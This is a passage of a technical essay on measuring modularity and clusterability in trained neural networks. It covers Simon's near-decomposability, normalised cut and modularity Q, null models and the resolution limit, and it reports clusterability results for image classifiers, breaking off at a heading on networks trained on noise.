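# Measures of modularity, clusterability and synergy in trained neural networks, and whether they depend on the choice of tool

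## Decomposability, and what it would mean to measure it without relying on a tool

A system is decomposable to the extent that an investigator can divide it into parts, study them one at a time, and combine the results into an account of the whole. A desktop computer is decomposable, for example, because an engineer can test the power supply on a bench and predict how it will behave inside the case. Whether trained neural networks are decomposable is an open question, and it matters because most attempts to explain how a network works begin by dividing it into parts. Several numerical measures are meant to answer this question without first interpreting the parts. Modularity Q and the normalised cut treat the network as a graph and score its connections, while synergy and integrated information compare what the whole does with what its parts do. It is hard to know how much of each result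 comes from the network and how much from the way the measure divides it.

### Networks and their candidate parts

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through many simple arithmetic steps. Its basic element, the neuron, multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, write this as a recursion: h₀(x) = x for the input, hₗ(x) = φₗ(hₗ₋₁(x)) for the activations of layer l, and g(h_L(x)) for the output after the last layer L, where φₗ is the operation layer l performs. Training adjusts the weights automatically,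 in tiny steps, until the outputs fit a large set of examples, and no engineer assigns a job to any neuron.

Modern networks also contain larger components. In image networks, a channel is a set of neurons that apply the same small filter at every position in the picture. In the transformer, the design behind current language models, an attention head computes for each position in a text how much information to fetch from other positions. Some transformers have experts, which are parallel sub-networks, only a few of which run on any piece of text. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, which defines a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that activation space is a particular mixture of neurons, and an analyst may treat it as a part too. A *unit* is whatever a measure takes as its smallest part, whether a neuron, channel, head, expert or direction. A *partition*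 is a division of all the units into non-overlapping groups.

None of a neural network's built-in components has turned out to be a clean part. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that single neurons and attention heads respond to several kinds of feature, that some representations seem to extend across layers, and that whole layers are too coarse to serve as parts. The connections are little help in finding parts. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025), a paper on when a model counts as explainable, gives the example of a network with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and 1 output. This network has 37 nodes and 4×16 + 16×16 + 16×1 = 336 connections, and since every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, there is no gap at which to cut. If any set of connections may be a part, there are 2³³⁶ candidates, about 1.4 × 10¹⁰¹.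 Starting from the weights alone is no easier, because they form a single long vector with no obvious division, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) observes.

### Near-decomposability

The usual account of what it means for a complex system to have parts comes from Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions between its subsystems are weak, but not negligible, compared with the interactions within them. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on their aggregate state, not on the details of what happens inside them.

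Simon's example is a building with perfect outer insulation. Good but imperfect insulating walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the temperature starts out uneven everywhere, the cubicles within each room reach nearly the same temperature after several hours, while the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at one temperature. Simon put the rates of heat flow between cubicles into a matrix. When the cubicles are listed room by room, the large entries fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is below some small number ε.

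The smallest version has two rooms of two cubicles each. For each degree of difference, heat flows at a rate of 1 per hour between cubicles in the same room and 0.01 per hour between any two cubicles in different rooms. The difference between two cubicles in the same room then shrinks at a rate of 2.02 per hour, and the difference between the room averages shrinks at 0.04 per hour. If the cubicles start at 30 and 20 degrees in one room and 14 and 8 in the other, then after three hours the cubicles within each room differ by less than 0.03 degrees, while the room averages still differ by 12.4. After four days the room averages differ by 0.3 degrees.

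Near-decomposability is thus a matter of degree, and Simon acknowledged that it depends partly on the analyst's choices. How many systems qualify depends on ε. In chemistry, an ε just below the strength of a covalent bond divides a substance into its molecules. Hydrogen bonds are about eight to ten times weaker, and an ε below their strength would group hydrogen-bonded molecules together. Simon also thought it "somewhat arbitrary" where to stop dividing a system and which subsystems to treat as elementary.

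### Three outcomes of a search for mechanisms

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson built a theory of scientific discovery on Simon's idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* describes the book as the earliest clear statement of the "new mechanism", a school which holds that explaining a phenomenon means finding the mechanism behind it. The book's opening part describes two linked strategies. Decomposition splits an activity of the whole system into simpler operations, and localization assigns each operation to a component. Both strategies assume that the system is at least nearly decomposable, and Bechtel and Richardson held that only the results can show whether that assumption was realistic.

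The search can end in one of three ways. In *simple localization*, a single component accounts for the phenomenon, as when one specialised enzyme catalyses a given reaction. In *complex localization*, several components perform different operations and pass their results along, and factors internal to each component determine what it does. In an *integrated system*, the organisation of the whole helps to determine what each component does, through feedback or mutual correction, so no component has its own function that an investigator could isolate. Biochemists' description of cell metabolism changed from the second kind to the third. In the early twentieth century they treated metabolism as a linear sequence of steps, until the discovery of what coenzymes do made the linear models look drastically oversimplified.

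An integrated system has no parts that make sense separately, but it can still be explained, and one chapter of the book is titled "Integrated Mechanisms". In a language model, simple localization might mean that one attention head carries out a task alone, and complex localization that a chain of heads and neurons carries it out in stages. The model would be integrated with respect to the task if every head's contribution depended on the state of most other heads. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) applies the same two strategies to deep networks under the heading of explainable AI.

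Researchers localize functions mainly by ablation. They switch a part off, for instance by setting its activation to zero, and record how the output changes. Bechtel and Richardson warn against inferring the part's function directly from that change. A radio may hum when someone removes a resistor, but that does not mean the resistor's function is to suppress hum.

Simon expected near-decomposability to be common in nature, because complex systems evolve much faster when they can assemble from stable intermediate parts. Bechtel and Richardson, following the biologist Richard Levins and the philosopher William Wimsatt, replied that parts which evolve together can specialise and lose their independence, so a system may start out decomposable and become less so. Training a network is arguably more like this second process, since it usually adjusts all the weights together from the start, but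 neither argument shows whether a particular network is decomposable.

### When a search finds nothing

If a researcher looks for parts in a network and finds none, either the network is an integrated system or the method missed its parts. Bechtel and Richardson make a similar distinction. In what they call false localization, the system has components, but investigators have picked the wrong ones or the wrong level of analysis. In the more radical kind of failure, the system was not decomposable in the first place.

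Some philosophers defend the radical reading for biology. *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, a follow-up to a 2013 paper by Silberstein and Chemero, argues that context-dependence and global constraints often make both localization and decomposition fail in complex organisms, and that network approaches do not create this failure. In artificial networks, the best recent case of failure is one where the method was at fault. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at every time step, on 11 cognitive tasks. They then asked whether two tasks with no shared computational requirements relied on separate parts of the network. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and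 the other was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. They tested this with double dissociation, a neuroscience criterion that requires ablating one part to impair the first task but not the second, and ablating another part to do the reverse.

In networks whose neurons use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, dividing the neurons into groups gave a double-dissociation score of 0.00. Earlier researchers had concluded from the behaviour of single neurons that such networks lack modular structure. Saha and colleagues then kept the weights the same but divided activation space into groups of directions instead. The score was 0.37 when they rotated the axes, and 0.47 when they used a more general linear map, which can also stretch and skew them.

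This shows that finding no specialised neurons is different from finding no separable parts. It does not show that every apparently integrated network has hidden parts. A search over richer descriptions has more ways to succeed. Saha and colleagues did test their ablations on data held back from the fitting, but 0.47 is still well below the scores for networks with a different activation function, softplus, which were between 0.59 and 0.73 at every level.

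When a tool finds no separate part in a network, a direct measure of decomposability could show whether the tool missed one or the network has none. Lee and colleagues call decomposability "a property, not a procedure". Their definition applies to classifiers, networks that sort inputs into classes, and focuses on inputs near the decision boundary, where a small change can flip the predicted class. A set of components counts as a decomposition if their combined predictions rarely differ from the original network's on these inputs, the components overlap little, and each is substantially smaller than the whole network. The analyst sets a threshold for each requirement and another for how close to the boundary an input must be. Language transformers largely met the standard, but vision models frequently violated it, which Lee and colleagues think suggests intrinsic barriers to decomposition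 in many visual tasks.

However, integration is harder to prove than decomposability, because a single partition that meets the standard shows that a network is decomposable, while showing that it is integrated requires ruling out every partition. A computer could check all of the roughly 69 billion ways to divide the 37-node network described earlier into two groups, but a single layer of 1,000 neurons has more than 10³⁰⁰ such divisions, too many to check. Lee and colleagues' software tests only the candidates it constructs, as any practical method must. Its failures on vision models are therefore evidence against decomposability, but they don't rule out a better candidate.

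### Six choices behind every measure

Defining a measure of decomposability requires choosing the units, the relation between them, the partition, the inputs, the timescale and the null model.

The choice of units can change the answer even for Simon's building. Suppose the four cubicle temperatures in the small example are replaced with four other quantities: the average of the whole building, the difference between the two rooms, and the difference between the cubicles in each room. Each of these changes at its own rate, independently of the others. A system that was nearly decomposable into two rooms is now perfectly decomposable into four parts, none of which is a place in the building. For a building, there is a strong argument for keeping the original units, because cubicles are real things and differences of averages are not. The corresponding argument for neurons is that the nonlinear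 function usually acts on each neuron separately, so the neuron axes are not arbitrary. Even so, the tanh networks show that functions need not line up with those axes. According to *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), redrawing the units can expose more natural pieces of computation while weakening the link back to the original model.

In a building, heat flow is the obvious choice for the relation between units. In a network, an analyst might use the size of the weight between two neurons, the correlation of their activations, the information they share, or how much ablating one affects the other. These measures can give different results. Two unconnected neurons may have correlated activations because the same input drives both, and a large weight transmits nothing if the neuron that feeds into it never activates.

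An analyst must also decide how many groups the partition can have, whether they should be similar in size, and whether to score the best partition or an average over many. Without a rule about size, a search can often score well by separating one weakly connected unit from the rest of the network, which isn't very informative.

Unlike weights, activations depend on the input, so every measure that uses activations requires a choice of inputs. Sharkey and colleagues describe how this choice affects sparse dictionary learning, a popular method that represents activations as sums of a few directions from a long learned list. Dictionaries trained on general text mostly lacked a good direction for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations had one. Sharkey and colleagues consider this a defect in a method that many hoped would find the fundamental units of a network's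 computation.

The small building has two parts at hour three but in effect one by day four, so the number of parts depends on the timescale. For a language model, the scale might be a single layer, one full pass from input to output, or the thousands of passes that produce a long text, with earlier output fed back in as input. Groups of units that hardly interact within one pass can still influence each other through the text.

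That leaves the null model, the randomised system with which a score is compared. A search will find a best partition even in noise, so a raw score means little on its own. The four cubicles form six pairs, two with a strong link and four with a weak one. Shuffling these strengths among the pairs gives 15 possible arrangements. In three of them, including the original, the strong links join two separate pairs of cubicles. In the other twelve, they join three cubicles in a chain, with only weak links to the fourth. All 15 can be divided by cutting only weak links. The building is clearly nearly decomposable, but no more so than its shuffled copies, and a report that gave only one of these facts would mislead.

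### Three kinds of dependence

A verdict is *tool-relative* if it changes when a reasonable analyst applies a different method to the same network. How much that matters depends on which differences in method change the verdict.

Some verdicts depend on the *procedure*, meaning the search algorithm, the random seed or the statistical estimator. Saha and colleagues' results include two examples. In the tanh networks, assigning neurons to tasks by how strongly their activity varied with each task gave a score of 0.00, while an optimised assignment of the same neurons gave 0.08. In the softplus networks, general linear maps scored 0.70 and rotations scored 0.73. Rotations are among the permitted linear maps, so an ideal search for the highest score would have scored at least as high with the general maps. But Saha and colleagues fitted the maps to make each part sufficient for its task, rather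 than to maximise the score. Dependence on the procedure resembles ordinary measurement error, because there is a quantity for the procedures to approximate and better searches should bring their results closer together.

A measure's score can depend on how the network is described, and more computing does not remove that dependence. Different sets of weights can give exactly the same output for every input, and replacing one such set with another is called a *function-preserving change*. The simplest example is renumbering the neurons in a layer, which should not affect any sensible measure. Other changes alter the weights themselves, so two analysts may correctly measure two versions of a network that behave identically and still report different scores. Whether this discredits the measure depends on what it is meant to describe. A score that differs between equivalent versions cannot be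 a property of the function they compute. It may still correctly describe one particular set of weights, but it then supports no conclusion about every network that behaves the same way.

Dependence on a *stated reference* can be harmless. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second through a train moving at 30 has a velocity of 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Each figure is objectively true or false once its frame is named, and adding or subtracting the train's velocity converts one into the other. Inputs, timescale and null model can serve as the frame for a claim about decomposability. Another laboratory could refute the claim that "on English news text, within a single pass, this network splits into two groups more cleanly than copies with shuffled weights". Shortening the claim to "this network is modular" makes it misleading because it omits the reference.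 Unlike velocities, decomposability scores generally cannot be converted from one reference to another. For example, nobody can calculate a network's score on computer code from its score on news text.

### Tool-independence, realism and agreement

Tool-independence is a property of verdicts, whereas realism is the claim that a network has whatever organisation it has whether or not anyone measures it. A realist can accept that every existing tool is poor, since temperature was real even when early thermometers disagreed, and can even expect good tools to return different parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) criticises the assumption of a "One True Decomposition". Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without supposing that only one level is real, and a network might likewise have several sound decompositions that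 serve different purposes. For example, the number of directions into which a sparse dictionary breaks activations depends on the experimenter's settings. Researchers tend to see this as a problem because they assume that one correct list exists. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

Under their pluralism, tools need not all find the same parts. But an unqualified claim that a network has no separable parts must still hold at every level and for every choice of units.

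Agreement between observers is limited evidence that a result doesn't depend on the tool. Ten laboratories that run the same code on the same weights should report the same score, and ten measures that all use neurons as their units may agree because they share that choice. Agreement is informative when the methods differ in the choices that could have produced the result. Simon raised a more general problem, which is that complex systems that are not hierarchical may to a considerable extent "escape our observation and our understanding". He left open whether people understand the world because it is hierarchical or whether it appears hierarchical because they cannot observe or understand the rest, though he thought the first was at least half the truth. To the extent that the second is true, observers would agree in finding parts wherever they looked because they share the same limitation.

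## How a weight graph is built and scored for modularity

The weights of a trained network form a table of interaction strengths, much like Simon's table of heat flows. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) convert a network into a *weight graph*, in which the nodes are units and the edge strengths are the sizes of the weights. They then search for groups of units with strong edges inside and weak edges between. The procedure needs only the weights, not any inputs, but every step of the conversion leaves out something that affects what the network computes.

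### From network to graph

In a network made only of fully connected layers, every neuron becomes a node, including the input pixels and the outputs. Two neurons in adjacent layers get an edge whose strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. Other pairs get no edge. Filan and colleagues often prune their networks by setting most of the weights to zero near the end of training, and they drop any neuron left with no connections.

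Taking absolute values discards the signs of the weights, so a neuron that computes x₁ + x₂ has the same edges as one that computes x₁ − x₂. The edges also have no direction, so the graph does not record which of two neurons feeds the other. The graph also leaves out the activation function and each neuron's bias, the constant added to its weighted sum. A large negative bias can keep a neuron permanently inactive, yet the neuron's edges still count in full.

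Convolutional networks, the usual design for images, need an extra step because one channel acts on another through a small grid of weights, often three by three. Filan and colleagues make each hidden channel a node and add up the absolute values in the grid to get the weight of the edge between two channels. This discards the pattern in the grid. For example, a filter that detects vertical edges in an image, with a column of −1s, a column of 0s and a column of 1s, gives a graph edge with a weight of 6, and so does a filter that blurs the image with nine weights of ⅔. Squaring the entries instead of taking absolute values gave similar results. The graph also omits the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end, so these cannot belong to any group.

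Many convolutional networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's activations to a standard spread and then multiplies them by a learned factor γ. A raw weight can therefore be a poor measure of a connection's strength. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) gives the correction, which multiplies the weight by γ/√(σ² + ε), where σ is the running standard deviation of the activations and ε is a small constant. If σ is 0.1 and γ is 1, a weight of 0.5 becomes an edge of about 5. Batch normalisation also shifts the activations, but the graph ignores this shift, just as it ignores biases. Because σ comes from training data, the graph is not fully independent of inputs.

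Some networks have skip connections, which carry a channel's output past the next layer to a later one. Hod and colleagues treat such a channel as a separate neuron for each layer it feeds, so the same channel can be in two groups.

Transformers need a different construction, because no single weight connects two attention heads. Each head adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which later heads read. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) multiply the matrix that describes what an earlier head writes by the matrix that describes what a later head reads, then take the square root of the sum of the product's squared entries. They add up the results for the three ways a head reads the stream to get the strength of the link. Only heads are nodes, so the graph leaves out the transformer's neurons.

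Hod and colleagues also build a graph from neurons' activations, using the squared correlations between them over a set of images as edges. This graph can link neurons in any two layers, but it again depends on the inputs chosen. Squaring removes the sign here too, whereas *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) groups units with an algorithm that handles positive and negative correlations separately.

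### Normalised cut

Once the graph exists, a partition needs a score. The *degree* of a unit is the total strength of its edges, and the *volume* of a group, vol(X), is the sum of its units' degrees. W(X, X̄) is the total strength of the edges that run from group X to everything outside it. For a partition into k groups, the normalised cut is

n-cut(X₁, …, X_k) = W(X₁, X̄₁)/vol(X₁) + … + W(X_k, X̄_k)/vol(X_k).

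Lower values mean the groups are more cleanly separated. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) explains that dividing by volume discourages very small groups. For example, a group of one unit adds 1 to the total, the most any group can add, because all its edges leave the group.

Filan and colleagues interpret the score as a probability. If you pick one of the k groups at random, then pick one of the edges attached to its units with probability proportional to edge strength, the chance that the edge leads out of the group is n-cut/k. (An edge inside the group counts twice, once for each end.) Von Luxburg describes the same quantity as the chance that a random walker on the graph leaves its group at the next step. The probability describes edges rather than signals, because the walker can move backwards through the layers, unlike a signal in a feedforward network.

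If a division into twelve groups of equal volume were no better than chance, eleven twelfths of each group's edge weight would go to other groups, and n-cut would be 11. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the same research, notes that its formula, the one above, differs from the standard definition by a factor of 2. Scores from different papers may therefore need converting before comparison.

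### Modularity Q

Modularity Q, which Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced for networks in general, compares the edge weight inside groups with the amount expected by chance. Let m be the total edge weight in the graph, eₛ the weight inside group s and dₛ that group's volume. Then

Q = Σₛ [eₛ/m − (dₛ/2m)²].

The first term is the share of edge weight that lies inside the group. The second is the share expected in a random graph whose nodes have the same degrees. Q is 0 when all the units form one group, and it cannot exceed 1.

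When all k groups have the same volume, Q = 1 − (1 + n-cut)/k, so the two scores rank such partitions identically for a given k. N-cut needs k in advance, because putting everything into one group always gives a perfect score of 0. Q can conveniently compare partitions with different numbers of groups, but the results below show that the comparison is not neutral.

### A six-unit example

An example network has inputs x1 and x2, hidden units h1 and h2, and outputs y1 and y2. Two chains of units run through it, x1–h1–y1 and x2–h2–y2. The four weights within the chains are 1, and the four weights between them are 0.1.

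Each input and output has degree 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. Each hidden unit has edges on both sides, so its degree is 2.2. The total edge weight m is 4.4, and each channel has volume 1.1 + 2.2 + 1.1 = 4.4. Four edges of 0.1 run between the channels, so the crossing weight is 0.4. The n-cut is therefore 0.4/4.4 + 0.4/4.4 = 0.18, and the probability of leaving a group is half of that, 0.09. Each channel has an internal weight of 2, so Q = 2 × [2/4.4 − (4.4/8.8)²] = 0.41.

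Other partitions of the same graph score worse, apart from the single group, whose n-cut of 0 is automatic:

| Partition | Crossing weight | n-cut | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two channels | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Channels with the outputs swapped | 2.2 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| x1 alone, everything else together | 1.1 | 1.14 | −0.03 |
| The three layers | 4.4 | 3.00 | −0.38 |
| One group | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Searching for the best partition

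Six units can be split into two groups in only 31 ways, but finding the lowest n-cut is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently on every large graph. Filan and colleagues use normalised spectral clustering, which solves an easier version of the problem.

The algorithm starts from the normalised Laplacian, a matrix with one row and one column per unit. Its diagonal entries are 1, and the entry in row i and column j is minus the share of unit i's edge strength that goes to unit j. The algorithm then finds the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per unit, that the matrix only multiplies by a constant, its eigenvalue. Each unit's k numbers, one from each eigenvector, are its coordinates, which place strongly linked units close together. The standard k-means method then sorts these points into k clusters by repeatedly assigning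 each point to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its points. Filan and colleagues use k = 12 and normally run k-means from ten random starts.

In the six-unit network, the smallest eigenvalue is 0 and its eigenvector is 1 for every unit. The next eigenvalue is 0.18, and its eigenvector is 1 for the units of one channel and −1 for those of the other. The three units of one channel are therefore at (1, 1) and the three of the other are at (1, −1), so k-means easily separates the two channels.

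On larger graphs, the algorithm usually only approximates the best division. An exact solution would need eigenvectors that take only a few permitted values, one for each group, but the algorithm lets them take any value and rounds afterwards. Von Luxburg warns that nothing guarantees the quality of the result. She cites a ladder-shaped graph that a closely related algorithm always cuts the wrong way. With 200 nodes, the best division cuts 2 edges and the algorithm cuts 50. So a poor n-cut may only mean that the algorithm missed a better division.

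Von Luxburg's derivation implies that no partition into k groups can have an n-cut below the sum of the k smallest eigenvalues. In the six-unit network that sum is 0 + 0.18, which proves that the two channels are the best possible pair of groups. For a large network, a high sum would rule out every good partition, but this proof of integration would apply only to that weight graph, with those units and that k.

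Researchers who use Q usually search with the Louvain algorithm, which moves nodes between groups, and then merges whole groups, as long as Q keeps rising. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, found that on neural networks it tends to return groups that span too few layers. The random graph behind Q allows an edge between any two nodes, whereas a layered network has edges only between neighbouring layers, so grouping neighbouring layers together raises Q even when the network has no other structure. For example, in a network with four layers of two neurons each and every weight equal to 1, the two neurons in a layer are interchangeable, yet separating the first two layers from the last two gives a Q of 0.17, while dividing the network lengthwise gives 0. N-cut, for which lower is better, has the same bias, at 0.67 for the first division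 and 1 for the second. Comparing the network with copies whose weights are shuffled within each layer removes most of this problem, because the copies have the same layers. Soligo and colleagues instead leave the input layer out of the initial search and then merge groups, partly according to how well they match the correlations between neurons' activations.

### High scores in random graphs

In 2004, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral showed in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* that graphs with no planned structure can have a high Q. They studied graphs in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link. With 200 nodes and a 2% chance, a random division into seven groups would put about 8 links inside each group. But there are so many possible divisions that one with about 36 links inside each group typically exists. By their formula, this gives a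 Q of about 0.49, higher than the score of the six-unit network with its two obvious channels.

A raw Q is therefore not evidence that training produced groups. Guimerà and colleagues conclude that researchers must always compare it with the Q of a random graph. In large random graphs, Q is proportional to the number of links per node raised to the power −2/3, so a graph with eight times as many links per node has a quarter of the Q. Pruning a network should thus raise the Q expected by chance.

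Their result is compatible with the groups in a random graph being real. Those groups have more links inside them than between them, and a system wired that way could be nearly decomposable by luck. The result also doesn't count against a network that scores better than its random counterparts.

The six-unit network fails that comparison. Shuffling the weights within each layer gives 36 equally likely arrangements, and six of them, including the original, allow an n-cut of 0.18. In two of the six, the best grouping puts both inputs in one group and both outputs in the other, so the groups are not channels.

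### Small groups that Q cannot see

Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection* (2007), proved that maximising Q can merge groups that are plainly separate. Merging two groups raises Q whenever the weight between them exceeds the amount expected by chance, which is the product of their volumes divided by 2m. As the rest of the graph grows, m grows and the expected amount shrinks, until a single link between the two groups exceeds it.

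Their example is a ring of 30 groups. Each group has five nodes, all linked to one another, and a single link joins it to each neighbouring group. Each group has a volume of 22 and 2m is 660, so the expected number of links between any two groups by chance is 22 × 22/660 = 0.73. Neighbouring groups have one link, so merging them in pairs raises Q from 0.876 to 0.888. The effect also appears in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 306 neurons in their data. The best partition had 4 groups, but searching inside each of them revealed 15 in total.

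So Q is not a reliable guide to how many parts a network has, or to whether a group it finds has parts of its own. The large groups may still be valid collections of smaller ones. The limit also depends on how the connections are spread. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, took the weight of each group's outside links in the ring and spread it evenly over all the other groups. Each pair of groups then shares about 0.07, well below 0.73, so merging them never raises Q. An unpruned neural network, where every neuron has some link to every neuron in the next layer, may be closer to this case than to the ring.

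An adjustable version of Q multiplies the chance term by a setting γ, with higher values favouring smaller groups. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (2011) reports that this version still tends to merge small groups and split large ones, and that avoiding both at once seems basically impossible. Li and colleagues try 16 values of γ between 0.5 and 2 and keep the partition with the highest adjusted Q. Taken literally, that rule should always choose 0.5, and hence the coarsest groups, because a larger γ only increases the amount subtracted. According to *Estimating the resolution limit of the map equation in community detection* (2014), every overall score for a flat partition must either have some resolution limit or take a resolution setting from outside. With N-cut, the researcher supplies that setting by choosing the number of groups, k, so getting twelve groups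 is not evidence that the network has twelve.

### Many partitions with nearly the same score

Even when the highest-scoring partition is the right one, a huge number of others may score almost as well. Good and colleagues showed that if a graph consists of k similar, sparsely connected groups, merging two of them lowers Q by at most 2/k². With 20 groups, the loss is at most 0.005. There are at least 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, ways to combine 20 connected groups into larger ones, and about 5 × 10¹³ if every group has links to every other. Many of these combinations score close to the best, and the problem gets worse as the number of groups grows. Dense weighted graphs may escape the resolution limit, but they have more near-ties than sparse ones.

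High-scoring partitions of the same network can also differ substantially. In the metabolic network of the bacterium *Treponema pallidum*, Good and colleagues found that these partitions differed mainly in their largest groups rather than in small details.

This undermines the list of groups that a search returns. The score is more reliable, since near-ties have nearly equal scores by definition, so a claim about how clusterable a network is can hold even if nobody can say which units belong together. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) clustered the attention heads of the language model GPT-2 ten times with different random seeds, and Q varied only from 0.264 to 0.285. Agreement with the first partition, on a scale where 1 is identical and 0 is chance, averaged 0.84 but fell as low as 0.67. Five "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy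 what followed it, still shared a group every time. A grouping that persists across the near-ties is much better evidence than any single partition. Good and colleagues also warn that comparing Q between networks can mislead, because the highest attainable Q tends to rise with the size of the graph and the number of groups in it.

### No best algorithm for every graph

Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, asked whether a better algorithm could settle such disagreements. They treat finding groups as working backwards from a finished graph to the process and groups that generated it. They prove that the answer is never unique, because different processes with different groups can produce exactly the same graph. They also prove that every algorithm has the same accuracy when averaged over all possible problems of this kind,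 so one that does better on some graphs must do worse on others.

One example is a karate club of 34 members that split after a dispute. Researchers often test algorithms by checking whether they recover the two factions. But under a standard statistical model, dividing the club into leaders and followers explains the friendships better than dividing it into the two factions, and both divisions are reasonable descriptions.

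The theorems average over all possible problems, so they give equal weight to graphs that no training process would ever produce. Peel and colleagues stress that one method may well be best within a restricted class of problems. Trained networks could be such a class, but this cannot be established from the theorems. The theorems also do not make the scores arbitrary. For example, the two channels in the six-unit network have an n-cut of 0.18 whichever algorithm finds them.

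The theorems rule out treating an algorithm's output as the network's true parts merely because the algorithm performed well elsewhere. Researchers can check an algorithm's output on artificial test graphs because they planted the groups themselves. An ordinary trained network has no planted groups, so any check has to use evidence from outside the graph. Hod and colleagues use the network's behaviour as evidence. They ablate units that were clustered together within a layer and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from ablating random sets of the same size in the same layer.

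## What clusterability tests found in trained networks

Filan and colleagues ran the founding experiments on clusterability, computing n-cuts for image classifiers of several sizes. A network's *absolute clusterability* is its raw n-cut, where a lower score means cleaner groups. Its *relative clusterability* is how that score compares with those of shuffled copies. A network can do well on one and badly on the other, so calling a network clusterable without saying which measure is meant is ambiguous.

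They made each shuffled copy by randomly rearranging the weights within each layer. For convolutional networks, they instead shuffled the edge strengths between channels after building the graph. A copy therefore keeps the original's layers and each layer's collection of weights, including the zeros, and differs only in how the weights are arranged. They ran the same clustering algorithm on 50 copies of each network, always with k = 12 groups, and counted how many networks scored lower than all 50 of their copies. A network with no special arrangement would score lower than all 50 by chance about once in 51 attempts.

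### Image classifiers and their shuffled copies

The simplest networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images. Before training, their n-cuts were between 10.2 and 10.4. Filan and colleagues trained five networks in each of several ways. The methods included dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step, and L1 and L2 regularisation, which penalise large weights in proportion to their size and their square respectively. They then pruned 90% of the weights. All the networks classified about 98% of new digits correctly.

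| Training | Pruned | Mean n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | No | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | No | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | No | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 | No | 9.64 | 9.39 | 1 of 5 |
| No regularisation | Yes | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | Yes | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | Yes | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
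| L2 | Yes | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

Every network trained without L1 or L2 regularisation was more clusterable than all its copies. Results for convolutional networks were less consistent. Small ones trained on the same digits without regularisation were never more clusterable than all their copies, whether or not they were pruned. Larger VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 colour photographs usually were only when training combined dropout with pruning.

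Filan and colleagues also tested six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Clustering was less stable at this size, so they used 100 shuffled copies and ran k-means from 100 random starts instead of ten. Five networks scored below all 100 copies, and Inception-V3 scored below 99 of them. The last column of the table is the n-cut divided by 12, the average share of a group's edge weight that leads out of the group.

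| Network | n-cut | Shuffled copies (mean ± standard deviation) | Reduction | Edge weight leaving a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.800 | 8.213 ± 0.019 | 5.0% | 65% |
| VGG-19 | 7.330 | 7.655 ± 0.043 | 4.2% | 61% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 ± 0.28 | 7.2% | 66% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 ± 0.001 | 0.9% | 53% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 ± 0.001 | 1.4% | 34% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 ± 0.007 | 1.1% | 24% |

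These differences are statistically solid but small. In VGG-16, 65% of the average group's edge weight goes to other groups, compared with 68% in the shuffled copies. Simon's near-decomposability requires weak interactions between parts, so a group that sends about two-thirds of its edge weight outside does not qualify. A larger percentage gap also does not always mean stronger statistical evidence. ResNet-34 scores less than 1% better than its shuffled copies, but the copies vary so little that the gap is dozens of standard deviations. ResNet-18 has the largest percentage gap and the weakest statistical evidence, at about two standard deviations.

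Inception-V3 has by far the cleanest groups, but those in its shuffled copies are almost as clean. Filan and colleagues attribute its low score to its modular architecture, which its designers chose before training. The raw score is therefore the one to use for judging whether the finished network has weakly connected groups, and the comparison with the copies is for studying what training contributes.

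### Networks trained on noise

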